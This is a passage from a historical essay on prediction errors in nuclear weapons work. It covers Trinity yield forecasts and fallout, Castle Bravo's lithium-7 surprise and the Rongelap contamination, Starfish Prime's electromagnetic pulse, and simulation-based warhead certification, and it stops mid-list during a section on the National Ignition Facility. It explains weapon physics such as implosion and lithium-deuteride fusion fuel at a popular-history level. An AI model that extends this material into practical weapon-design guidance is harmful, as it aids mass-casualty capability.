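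The bombs, however, would use plutonium from reactors. In a reactor, a plutonium-239 nucleus sometimes absorbs a neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240. Physicists began to expect this when experiments meant for a different kind of bomb suggested that such absorption was common. They also feared that the new isotope might split spontaneously much more often, but they had no theory to predict the rate. In the spring of 1944, Segrè's measurements began to cast doubt on the gun design. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) recounts that by July he had confirmed that reactor-made plutonium released so many neutrons that a gun bomb would go off before its pieces had come together.

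The theorists had not foreseen this fault when they chose the gun design in 1943. By the time the first reactor-made samples arrived, they had predicted that the samples would contain plutonium-240 and suspected that it would cause trouble, but they needed a measurement to know how much.

Segrè's earlier measurements were also accurate, but he had made them on plutonium from a different source, and the bomb's plutonium lay outside their validation domain. Testing the gun could not reveal the problem either. By August 1944 engineers had thoroughly proved that it could fire at the required speed, yet it could not be used with the bomb's plutonium. But a small sample of the right material was enough to discover the fault without setting off a bomb.

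Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another enormous factory, which could not have been ready in time. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, assembling the bomb much faster than a gun could. The official history calls implosion the only real hope, "and from current evidence a not very good one".

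### Why the laboratory tested only one of the bombs

In theory the uranium gun would still work, and the United States dropped Little Boy, the bomb built around it, on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without having tested a complete bomb. According to Carr, the laboratory had rigorously tested every component and checked by experiment how close the uranium pieces were to critical, and the chance of a malfunction was tiny. Uranium-235 was also scarce. In late 1945 the factories were making only about half a bomb's worth each month, so a test would have used up months of production. The scientists expected a yield of at least 5 kilotons and probably about 15, and the bomb yielded about 15.

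The scientists at Los Alamos had much less confidence in implosion than in the gun design. Implosion relied on metal behaving in a way nobody had seen, under pressures far beyond ordinary experience. The calculations were too hard to do by hand, so the theorists had to wait for punched-card machines. Early photographs of collapsing metal cylinders showed jets of material running ahead of the rest, and some people at the laboratory wondered whether the jets were an optical illusion.

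Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who ran the test, gave two reasons for holding it. He wrote that Oppenheimer and most of the group leaders considered a test essential because of the "enormous step" from experiments and theory to a practical device. The second reason was that if the first implosion bomb failed over Japan, the Americans would lose the advantage of surprise, and the Japanese might recover the plutonium.

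The laboratory held the test, which Oppenheimer named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Two days earlier, the physicist Edward Creutz had set off an identical implosion device without plutonium to see whether the explosives would squeeze it properly. The first results suggested that they would not and that Trinity would fail. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, rechecked the data over the next few hours and concluded that Trinity would probably work. George Kistiakowsky, who was in charge of the explosives, bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that they would work, and won.

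### How big the Trinity explosion would be

Most predictions of Trinity's yield were much too low. Atomic Archive's *Countdown* reports that the laboratory still considered 4 kilotons the most probable figure on 10 July. Scientists not directly involved in the test also ran a betting pool on the yield. James Conant, who chaired the government's National Defense Research Committee, had privately settled on 4.4 kilotons, according to *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* (1945), the recollections he wrote down the day after the test.

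The table compares these predictions with the official yield of 21 kilotons and with a reassessment of 24.8.

| Forecast | Kilotons | Result ÷ forecast, if 21 | Result ÷ forecast, if 24.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer's entry in the pool (by reputation) | 0.2 | 105 | 124 |
| Most probable yield, 10 July | 4 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Conant's own figure | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Top of the range used to plan the test | 10 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
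| Isidor Rabi's entry in the pool | 18 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Top of the range used to plan for safety | 20 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Edward Teller's entry in the pool | about 45 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Rabi won the pool, but his guess is not evidence of skill. He entered late and chose 18 because others had already taken all the low numbers.

The planners designed their measurements for yields between 0.1 and 10 kilotons. They did not attach a confidence level to this range, but as a 90% range it would have an interval score of about 11.5 (lower is better) against the actual yield of 21 kilotons. A range from 0 to 50 kilotons, roughly the spread of the betting pool, would have scored much better, at 2.5.

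An underestimate of the yield is cautious for a general asking whether the bomb will be powerful enough, but dangerous for whoever decides where to put the observers. The safety planners recognised this and prepared for 20 kilotons, five times the expected yield. The explosion reached that figure and probably slightly exceeded it. Conant's notes record that people at the northern shelter, nearly six miles away, left in a hurry when their radiation meter went off the scale. The blast knocked Kistiakowsky down at the southern shelter.

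Even after the explosion, nobody knew the yield right away. Conant wrote that Oppenheimer first reported 2.1 kilotons, then found an error in converting a blast measurement and raised the figure to 7. By noon the best estimate was 10 to 15. Enrico Fermi, one of the project's leading physicists, dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated 10 kilotons from how far it carried them.

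The official figure of 21 kilotons is itself uncertain. The laboratory's chemists worked out the first careful figure, about 18 kilotons, by comparing unburned plutonium with the products of fission in debris. Their samples varied by about 20%, and many of the most useful products soon decayed, so later chemists could not measure them again. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) traced the figure of 21 to a Los Alamos chemist who revised the estimate in 1963 using data from two bomb tests at Bikini. They then examined thirteen pieces of glass that the explosion had made from desert sand. From the stable atoms that the short-lived products had left in the glass, they calculated 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2.

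Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, measured radioactive caesium and plutonium in four more pieces of the glass and obtained a yield of 9.1 kilotons, give or take 4.5. This does not show that the pre-test estimates were accurate. They say the result is too low because they assumed that caesium and plutonium settled into the glass in equal proportions. They also attribute it only to the bomb's plutonium core, and still accept 21 kilotons as the established total. An error of a few kilotons in the yield makes little difference to the score of someone who predicted 4 kilotons.

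### Oppenheimer's odds for the next bomb

One week after Trinity, Oppenheimer could give probabilities for the next plutonium bomb. In a letter of 23 July 1945 to two officers responsible for using the bombs, he put the chance that it would perform below its best at about 12%, the chance that it would yield less than 5 kilotons at about 6%, and the chance that it would yield less than 1 kiloton at about 2%. He told them to ignore the possibility that Little Boy would underperform. These figures assumed that every component worked, and he did not estimate the chance that one would fail.

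Oppenheimer's odds were probably for the chain reaction starting too early, the problem that had ruled out the plutonium gun. Stray neutrons appear at random, but physicists could measure their average rate and calculate how often one would start the reaction too early in an implosion bomb. He therefore had a basis for stating a probability without a long record of explosions.

The outcome could hardly confirm or refute his estimate of a 12% risk. The Nagasaki bomb, dropped on 9 August, performed fully, as did the two bombs of the same model that the United States tested at Bikini in 1946. Including Trinity, that makes four successes. If the risk had been 12% each time, there would still have been a 60% chance of four successes in a row. A 12% risk would start to look implausible only after about two dozen successes in a row.

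### Whether the air would burn

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at high enough temperatures nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If the fusion released enough heat, the reaction could keep spreading through the air. Carr writes that Bethe, and later the physicist Emil Konopinski, demonstrated that this could not happen.

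Fusion heats the gas, while the hot gas loses energy by radiating it away. If the gas loses energy faster than fusion can supply it at every temperature, the burning dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse under such conditions, so anyone relying on this argument has to assume a deliberately high fusion rate and check that the losses still exceed the heating. Exploratory engineers use margins in the same way. The answer is a bound, and it doesn't require an accurate estimate of the bomb's yield, which was badly misestimated.

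The bound held at Trinity and in later tests hundreds of times more powerful. But Trinity alone was weak evidence that the physicists had been careful enough, because if they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to say so. There were also good reasons to worry about mistakes in their calculations. Frisch and Peierls had used a cross section eight times too large. When Mark Chadwick put the inputs Oppenheimer listed in April 1943 into the formula Oppenheimer gave, he got a critical mass nearly 30% higher than Oppenheimer had reported. A calculation by such physicists was reassuring only if others had checked it and its margin was much larger than their likely mistakes.

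Not everyone was completely reassured. In the hours before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. This annoyed General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, although he later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. The flash lasted much longer than Conant had expected, and he wrote that he instantly thought something had gone wrong and the atmosphere had caught fire.

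### Where the fallout would go

The physicists were slower to think about fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after an explosion. According to Groves, nobody at the laboratory raised it as a possible real problem until the physicist Joseph Hirschfelder did, about six months before the test. To study the risk, the staff blew up 100 tons of TNT on 7 May with radioactive material from Hanford running through the pile. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98% of the radioactive material went into the sky, much more than the staff had predicted.

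About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer gave a written assurance that even under the most extreme assumptions, "no community will be exposed to lethal or serious doses of radiation". He added that, in his opinion, nobody outside the area under the laboratory's control would be "measurably exposed". The army still kept 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready to evacuate people.

The second part of the assurance failed within hours. The cloud left a strip of detectable contamination about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide. Shortly before the test, the doctors had set the evacuation level at 15 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) an hour. That morning one monitor measured 20 in a canyon about twenty miles from the explosion. The leader of the monitoring teams measured 15 on a road near the village of Bingham, but did not order an evacuation because he believed that nobody lived in the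 worst areas.

He was wrong about that. A couple named Ratliff lived with their young grandson about a mile from the canyon, and the army had missed them when it mapped the area's residents. Doctors found them the next day and decided they could stay. Hempelmann later estimated the family had received 49 roentgens over six weeks. This was below the doctors' pre-test limit of 75 in two weeks, but a worker at an American nuclear site today may receive only about 5 in a year. The Ratliffs' house dogs developed raw, bleeding feet, and the government bought 75 cattle from nearby ranches after some of them developed skin injuries.

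The first part of the assurance is harder to judge. Nobody suffered an obvious radiation injury, and less debris fell in the first day than the scientists had expected. But it fell unevenly, so a low average did little to protect the people where the most fell. The TNT trial could not have shown this reliably, because its explosion was hundreds of times weaker and did not melt tons of desert soil and carry it into the sky. Nine years later, at the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific, fallout again reached people whom the planners had expected to be safe.

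Hempelmann, asked about Trinity decades afterwards, said, "We were just damn lucky." A US National Cancer Institute study published in 2020 concluded that the public's radiation doses from the test were too uncertain for any firm estimate of how many cancers the fallout had caused.

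## Nuclear tests that surprised their designers, 1954 to 1962

By the start of 1954 the United States had data from about forty nuclear tests, but its test planners still made large errors. On 1 March 1954 Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, yielded 15 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), though its designers had expected about 6. Its fallout reached inhabited islands more than 100 miles away. On 9 July 1962 Starfish Prime, a test in space, released about as much energy as planned, but it damaged satellites and put out streetlights in Hawaii.

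### Bravo's yield

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The reaction that starts most easily joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive and expensive, so the designers at Los Alamos arranged for Bravo to make its own as it exploded. Their fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lighter form of lithium, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses with the deuterium around it. Only 40% of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6, and the designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute nothing to the explosion.

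But a neutron with more than about 2.8 million electronvolts of energy can break up lithium-7 too, and the fusion of deuterium with tritium gives off neutrons with 14 million electronvolts. Breaking up lithium-7 also makes tritium, and it leaves a slower neutron that can break up more lithium or split uranium elsewhere in the bomb. The neglected reaction therefore increased both fusion and fission. Fission supplied about 10 of the 15 megatons, according to *Castle Bravo revisited*, a historian's blog post (Wellerstein, 2013).

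Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives the usual account, in which the designers predicted 5 to 6 megatons, the result shocked them, and their miscalculation contaminated the islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it predicted 6 to 7 megatons, and also says that its scientists miscalculated.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history drawn from the archives of the task force that ran the tests, dispute part of this. They agree that the most probable yield was far below 15 megatons. But the task force's scientists had also asked Los Alamos for the largest yield that Bravo could possibly produce. On 18 February 1954, Los Alamos radioed back a figure of 15 megatons, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The task force planned for the maximum yield when protecting people and for the most probable yield when protecting equipment. The previous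 December, William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had told planners to place aircraft according to his own limit, which was higher than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

Other accounts give an upper limit below 15 megatons. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) gives an estimate of 4 to 8 megatons, and Wellerstein puts the maximum prediction at 6, though he had only skimmed Kunkle and Ristvet's report when he wrote his post. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, and they wrote partly to correct what they saw as unfair legends about the test. Still, they cite a specific message from before the explosion, which is better evidence than a later summary. The figures are also compatible if the designers thought 4 to 8 megatons likely but could not rule out 15.

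If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the measured yield was 2.5 times the designers' best estimate and equal to their upper limit.

### The rest of the Castle series

Bravo was the first of six tests in Operation Castle. The table gives yields in megatons, in order of firing, and compares the February 1954 schedule, a schedule revised after Bravo, and the measured yields that Kunkle and Ristvet list.

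| Test | Lithium-6 in the fuel | Expected in February | Expected after Bravo | Measured | Measured ÷ February figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 40% | 6 | – | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 7.5% | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Koon | 7.6% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Union | 95% | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Yankee | 40% | 8 (a different device) | 9.5 | 13.5 | not comparable |
| Nectar | not a mainly fusion device | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.69 | 0.94 |

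Three of the five comparable tests were about twice as powerful as expected, or more, and Yankee exceeded even its revised estimate by about 40%. The only accurate February estimate was for Nectar, which got most of its energy from fission, the process the designers had studied longest.

Lithium-7 made up over 90% of Romeo's lithium, which explains its excess yield well. But Union's lithium was only 5% lithium-7, and it still gave about twice the expected yield, so the designers probably underestimated something else too.

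A second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, designed Koon. The designers had expected between 0.33 and 3.5 megatons, but neutrons from the first stage heated the fusion fuel too early, and the yield was a third of the bottom of that range. After Bravo, planners had raised their estimate for Koon along with the others, which made it less accurate. Bravo had shown that their estimates for this kind of fuel were too low, but not that a particular design would fail. Livermore had a related device ready to fire, and the task force cancelled that test because Koon's result showed that the device would not work.

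The revised estimates for Union and Nectar were ranges, and the measured yields fell within them. The revised estimates for Romeo, Koon and Yankee were single numbers, and each was off by at least a quarter of the measured yield.

### Where Bravo's debris went

A more harmful error concerned the fallout. To predict where fallout will land, planners need to know where in the sky the debris starts, how fast it falls and which way the wind blows at each height. At Bikini the lowest winds blow westward. Between roughly 8,000 and 60,000 feet they usually blow eastward, towards the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik, and above that they turn westward again. The upper boundary is the tropopause, which separates the lower atmosphere, kept mixed by rising warm air, from the calmer stratosphere, where fine dust can stay for months or years.

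According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the planners used the clouds of small tests in Nevada and three larger ones in the Pacific to calculate that Bravo's cloud would rise to almost 100,000 feet. They assumed that the dangerous local fallout would come from a column 15 miles wide, reaching from the ground to the bottom of the stratosphere. They expected debris above that to stay up long enough to spread out and lose most of its radioactivity.

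They also added three margins:

- They counted fallout for 12 hours after the explosion, although earlier tests suggested that 6 would be enough.
- They included particles as small as 70 micrometres across instead of stopping at 100, which doubled the area they treated as dangerous.
- They widened the predicted path of the debris by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10.

These margins allowed for uncertainty about how debris would fall from the column, but not for the possibility that most of it would start outside the column.

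The planners had some evidence for their assumption. Mike, a 10.4-megaton test at nearby Eniwetok Atoll in 1952, seemed to have produced very little fallout, and the task force could account for only about 5% of its debris. Wellerstein offers a simpler explanation: Mike's fallout blew out over open sea, while the monitoring was done almost entirely on islands. The planners had taken a lack of measurements as evidence of little fallout. Before Mike, the task force had evacuated the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll. For Castle, its instructions were to make every effort to avoid evacuations.

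Some people doubted that the stratosphere would trap the debris. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled the cloud from the Mike test, reported in July 1953 that debris might have fallen from the stratospheric part of the cloud. The task force did not regard trapping as proven, and it rejected its weather officer's proposal to worry less about wind direction. But a particle falling at the standard rate of 5,000 feet an hour would take 12 hours to come down from 60,000 feet. The planners reasoned that by then the radioactivity would be weak and widely scattered, so they treated stratospheric fallout as mainly an academic question.

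Bravo's fireball grew more than three miles wide and lifted about ten million tons of pulverised coral. The cloud rose through the tropopause, and within ten minutes its head was 75 miles wide. Much of the coral was too coarse to stay up. Some grains that landed on Rongelap were half a millimetre across, seven times the smallest size in the planners' model. Dangerous debris began to reach the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll within five hours. A grain must average 12,000 feet an hour to fall from the tropopause in that time, more than twice the standard rate.

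About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, by Kunkle and Ristvet's count. Brookings reports that many people on Rongelap thought the powdery fallout was snow, and some played in it and ate it. The fallout also hit the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, one of whom died that September.

### Why scaling up a small test misled

Months before Bravo, scientists at a US Navy laboratory had tried another method, scaling up the fallout pattern of a 1.1-kiloton explosion on the ground in Nevada in 1951, part of a series called Jangle, to the yields planned for Castle. Their map showed the inhabited atolls well clear of danger. After Bravo they redid the map with the actual yield, assuming that distances grow with the cube root of the energy. Bravo was about 13,600 times as powerful as the Nevada shot, so they stretched every distance about 24 times,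 and the map still showed the atolls as safe.

Cube-root scaling works when a bigger explosion is an enlarged copy of a smaller one. But the tropopause stays at about 60,000 feet whatever the size of the bomb. Bravo's cloud passed through it and spread sideways, which a 1.1-kiloton cloud does not do. Bikini also had more complicated winds than Nevada, and wet coral instead of dry desert soil. Bravo was far outside the validation domain, and the planners partly knew this. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, they had little confidence in maps scaled up from Nevada. The planners' own model also drew on larger explosions, but it too left out the cloud's sideways spread.

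Norair Lulejian, an air force officer who studied fallout, later wrote that if anyone had extrapolated the Jangle pattern, the task force would never have fired Bravo. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that someone had extrapolated it. They add that Lulejian's method, applied to the stem of Bravo's cloud with the actual winds, puts the danger zone north-west of the inhabited atolls. He had developed his ideas about clouds from bombs set off on towers or dropped from aircraft, which draw up dust differently from Bravo.

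Measurements of Bravo's fallout did not immediately show what had gone wrong, and three groups mapped it from different assumptions. Lulejian's organisation put 80% of the radioactivity in the stem of the cloud and 20% in the head, while the navy laboratory put about 90% of the fallout in the head. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, also attributed most of it to the head. All three maps roughly matched the readings on the islands and differed mainly over the open sea, where nobody had taken measurements. After the Yankee test in May, oceanographers collected water samples over a large area and found a wide pattern like the one on the navy's map. Flights through other clouds in 1956 found radiation 5 to 10 times as strong in the head as in the stem. A standard American handbook on nuclear weapons nevertheless reprinted the map from Lulejian's organisation for years.

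Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for the weapons, told the press that the wind had shifted. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the forecast for the important high-altitude winds was off by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error but in an unlucky direction.

### What would have happened at 6 megatons

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been in the fallout even if Bravo had given its expected yield, because cloud size does not depend strongly on yield. Union, at 6.9 megatons, made a cloud that rose 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes.

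This shows that debris would probably have reached the islands, but not how much. By their figures, someone who had stayed on Rongelap would have received about 180 roentgens of radiation from Bravo. If the dose had been proportional to the yield, a 6-megaton explosion would have given about 70. This crude estimate is about 14 times what a worker at an American nuclear site is now allowed to receive in a year. The extra yield made the disaster worse but was not its main cause.

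The later tests suggest that the surface under the bomb mattered more. Romeo, fired on a barge in the water-filled crater that Bravo had left, was almost three-quarters as powerful as Bravo but added only about 9 roentgens on Rongerik, against Bravo's 190. Koon, fired on land with a hundredth of Romeo's yield, added about 5. The winds differed from day to day, so the comparison is imperfect. But a bomb on a barge lifts much less solid material, and, as Wellerstein explains, coral breaks into pieces large enough to fall back quickly while they are still highly radioactive. The planners knew that barges would reduce local fallout, but they put Bravo on the reef because its instruments needed long, straight pipes on solid ground.

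The planners had also considered some alarming effects that did not happen. Before Mike, they asked oceanographers and soil engineers whether the explosion could start an underwater landslide and send a tsunami across the Pacific. The oceanographers wrote that a destructive wave could "by no means be ruled out". The group as a whole judged the risk too small to change the test, but recommended precautions and a warning system. Two researchers studied whether dust from very large bombs could cool the Earth, and found no appreciable chance of it from the explosions they considered. The weather officer who wanted to relax the wind rules believed that a large bomb might set off a typhoon. His colleagues found errors in his theory, and a study during Castle found no lasting change in the weather. Mike's yield was close to the planned 10 megatons. The planners had thought about a range of side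 effects, but they were wrong about one that they had been modelling all along.

### Starfish Prime

Four years after Castle, the United States began to study explosions at the edge of space, partly to find out how they would affect missiles, radar and radio. In July 1962 a Thor rocket launched from Johnston Island in the Pacific carried a warhead of about 1.4 megatons about 250 miles up. The warhead worked as designed, and the surprises came from the later effects of its radiation.

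The first was an electromagnetic pulse, a brief and very strong burst of radio energy. It exceeded the range of many of the instruments meant to measure it. In Hawaii, about 900 miles away, around 300 streetlights went out, burglar alarms rang and a telephone company's microwave link failed.

Physicists already knew that nuclear explosions produce such pulses, but they had expected a much weaker one. They thought a high-altitude explosion would push electric charges apart near the bomb, somewhat as a bomb on the ground does. In April 1958, a small balloon-borne test called Yucca had produced a pulse about five times as strong as the oscilloscopes could record, with an electric field that pointed in an unexpected direction. The experimenters dismissed this as an oddity in how the signal had travelled.

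Conrad Longmire, a physicist at Los Alamos, worked out the main cause in about 1963, after the Starfish test:

1. The explosion sends out gamma rays, which cross empty space almost unhindered until they meet denser air about 12 to 25 miles above the ground.
2. There they knock electrons out of air molecules and drive them forward at nearly the speed of light.
3. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and an electron on a curved path gives off radio waves.
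4. The waves travel downwards alongside the gamma rays that keep producing new electrons, so the contributions add up to one sharp pulse.

The pulse comes from a huge layer of air, so it can reach everything within sight of the bomb. From 250 miles up, the horizon is about 1,400 miles away, so Hawaii was well within range. Physicists had known every step of this explanation for decades before the test, but had not put the steps together in this way.

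The second surprise was in space. The Earth's magnetic field traps fast electrons and protons in two large zones called the Van Allen belts, after James Van Allen, the American physicist who discovered them in 1958. Before Starfish, some scientists publicly worried that the bomb would disturb the belts. At a press conference in the spring of 1962, President Kennedy joked that the belt was Van Allen's and reported that Van Allen said the bomb would not disturb it.

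The test added an intense new belt of electrons, some of which were still there five years later. Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the result had contradicted all of its predictions. The radiation damaged the solar panels and electronics of several satellites. Two American ones, Transit 4B and TRAAC, stopped working within about five weeks. Telstar, the first active commercial communications satellite, was launched the day after the explosion and failed permanently in February 1963, although Soviet tests in space had by then added more electrons.

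Kennedy's joke at a press conference is a poor record of Van Allen's prediction, and Kennedy may have left out important qualifications. Van Allen knew that a bomb could create a radiation belt, because he had helped to measure one. In 1957 Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at Livermore, had suggested that electrons from a bomb's fission products would spiral along the Earth's magnetic field lines, bounce between the northern and southern hemispheres, and drift around the planet to form a shell. In August and September 1958 the United States tested the idea in Operation Argus, with three nuclear explosions over the South Atlantic. Instruments that Van Allen's group had built for the satellite Explorer IV detected the shells, confirming Christofilos's idea.

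The Argus shells faded within weeks, but they were a poor basis for predicting Starfish. Starfish was about 800 times as powerful as each Argus bomb, which yielded less than 2 kilotons. The Argus shells also lay farther from the Earth, in a region where natural radio waves soon knock electrons out of their trapped paths. Starfish put many of its electrons closer in, where they could last for years.

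### Three ways to be surprised

Some of these errors came from a wrong value for a process the model already included, as when Frisch and Peierls overestimated a cross section in 1940. The error in predicting the Starfish belt was mostly of this kind, since Argus had already confirmed how electrons become trapped, and only the number of new electrons and their lifetime still had to be estimated. Better measurements can correct a wrong value, and a margin can make it harmless if the people who set the margin know roughly how wrong they might be.

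In other cases the model lacked a process. Bravo's designers left out the breakup of lithium-7, and physicists before 1963 left out the bending of electrons in the upper air. More precise measurements of lithium-6 would not have helped with Bravo. A safety margin can still protect people from a missing process if it applies to the final result. The 15-megaton limit protected the aircrews near Bravo in this way, even if nobody who set it had the right reaction in mind. The extra 5 degrees on each side of the fallout path could not protect Rongelap, because the planners had added them to an intermediate step that described the wrong part of the cloud.

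The last kind is an effect outside the device that nobody is responsible for predicting. Weapon designers were responsible only for the yield, and the staff who set up the Starfish instruments wanted to record the pulse. Predicting what the pulse would do to a streetlight circuit in Honolulu does not seem to have been anyone's job. Telstar's engineers had designed it for the natural radiation belts, but it entered orbit one day after Starfish changed them. Fallout was likewise nobody's responsibility at Los Alamos until Joseph Hirschfelder raised it six months before Trinity. Assigning someone to predict an effect gives them a reason to look for contrary evidence, such as Plank's report about Mike's cloud, though Bravo showed that the prediction can still be wrong.

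## Warheads certified by simulation, and a fusion experiment it got wrong

The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear test explosions before stopping in 1992. Its warheads keep ageing and engineers keep replacing their parts, so someone has to predict, without setting one off, whether a warhead would work in its present state. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) write to the energy secretary every year. They judge whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing.

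### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. By 2006 the agency in charge of the laboratories had made it the principal method for certifying warheads, according to auditors at the GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

A warhead explodes in stages, and each has to go well enough for the next to start. For each stage, the physicists pick a quantity that must stay above some minimum. The margin is the gap between the value they expect and that minimum. They estimate how wrong both numbers could be and divide the margin by the total uncertainty.

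In an invented example, one stage must deliver at least 100 units of energy to the next. The physicists calculate that it delivers 130, give or take 8, and they know the minimum to within 6. The margin is 30 and the uncertainties add up to 14, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 2.1. Any ratio above 1 means that the stage would work even if its energy were as low, and the minimum as high, as the uncertainties allow. If ageing cuts the energy to 120 units, the ratio falls to 1.4, and the laboratory has a reason to replace something before the warhead fails. A different design might also have a calculated energy of 130 units, but if the physicists can calculate it only to within 30, its ratio is 30 ÷ 36, or 0.8, and they cannot vouch for it.

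The result depends on how they combine the uncertainties. If the two errors are independent, both are unlikely to be at their worst at once, and a statistician would take the square root of 8² + 6², which is 10. The first warhead's ratio then rises from 2.1 to 3 without any new evidence about the warhead.

In the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a committee reviewing the method for Congress concluded that it was a sound and valuable framework. Estimating the uncertainties was harder. A senior manager at Sandia called this "a goal at this point, not a reality" in a statement collected in the National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*. Physicists can estimate the size of an error only if they suspect it. Before Castle Bravo, physicists who left lithium-7 out of the yield calculation would not have listed it among the uncertainties.

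### Why designers stay close to what they have tested

The computer codes that simulate warheads contain approximations. Physicists adjusted many of these approximations until the codes reproduced old tests, so the codes are most reliable for warheads like the ones tested.

Suppose that a test once measured 130 units where the code gives 156, which is 20% too high. Engineers now replace a part, and the code gives 150 for the altered warhead. A careful physicist multiplies the measured 130 by the change the code predicts, 150 ÷ 156, and expects 125 rather than 150. She doesn't need to know why the code is 20% too high, as long as the error is about the same for the altered warhead. If it has grown to 21%, her prediction is off by only about one unit.

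With a very different design, she can't assume the code's error will be the same. If the code is 60% too high for the new design, the true figure is 94, below the minimum of 100, and the weapon fails. Many small changes to an old warhead can cause the same problem, since each moves it further from anything anyone has measured.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapon designers know things that are not in the codes or the archives. Designers they interviewed described the codes as approximations that had to be used with judgement. A designer had to know which results to distrust and which simplifications were harmless, and learned this by working beside older designers and seeing predictions succeed or fail in tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words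 or equations. They concluded that it would fade if designing and testing stopped and the designers retired without successors. Nuclear weapons could then, in a qualified sense, be uninvented, because anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of the skill.

They also cited the Soviet bomb project. Soviet physicists had detailed information from spies about the American plutonium bomb, yet they needed four years after the war to explode a copy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors, and no amount of design skill would have sped that up.

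The laboratories have responded with a large programme called stockpile stewardship. They test non-nuclear parts, study materials under extreme pressure, and run far more detailed simulations than designers could in the 1980s. Younger designers work with veterans and recalculate old tests, and physicists at one laboratory check the work of another. This restores some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought skilled judgement needs. But a designer who recalculates an old test can usually look up the result, so it is poor practice for predicting a new one.

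An episode in the 2000s gave the sociologists some support, although it concerned manufacturing rather than design. Engineers refurbishing an old warhead needed a material codenamed Fogbank, which the United States had stopped making. Few records of the process survived, and most of the people who had run it had left. Workers repeated the process as they understood it, but the product was wrong. They eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, and that modern purification removed it. The original makers hadn't known it mattered. The workers could correct the process because they could make samples and measure them, which nobody could do with a complete explosion.

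### A new kind of implosion

The laboratories also tried to predict something they had never made. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), completed at Livermore in 2009, fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which strike a capsule of deuterium and tritium about two millimetres across. The capsule's outer layer boils away and pushes the rest inwards, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. If the centre becomes hot and dense enough, nuclei fuse, and the helium they produce heats the surrounding fuel and makes more of it fuse. Physicists at NIF usually count a shot as ignition when fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered.

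Livermore wanted ignition by the end of September 2012. Its physicists had simulated laser fusion since the 1970s and checked their codes against smaller lasers. Nova, the last of these at Livermore, had delivered 120 kilojoules, and NIF delivered about fifteen times as much.

The campaign ended on 30 September without ignition, and an official admitted that it had also missed an intermediate milestone (Physics Today, *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, 2012). A few months earlier, *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) had summarised the opinions of ten outside experts for the government. They had no complaint about the laser, which worked very well. They thought the most important problem was that the best codes had predicted that the existing designs would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially, but the designs had done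 neither. The pressure at the centre was a third to a half of what ignition needed. An index of progress that would reach 1 at a fusion output of one megajoule (the energy in about a quarter of a kilogram of TNT) stood at 0.1.

The energy shortfall was much larger than that index suggests, because self-heating makes the output rise steeply near ignition. A shot on 21 March 2012 released only about 1.2 kilojoules, roughly 1/800 of a megajoule.

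The reviewers blamed several effects that the codes had left out or underestimated:

- The X-rays pushed the capsule less strongly than the codes predicted. To match the measured implosions, physicists had to multiply the push by a correction that changed during the shot and reached 60%. Better data on the capsule's material later reduced this to about 20%.
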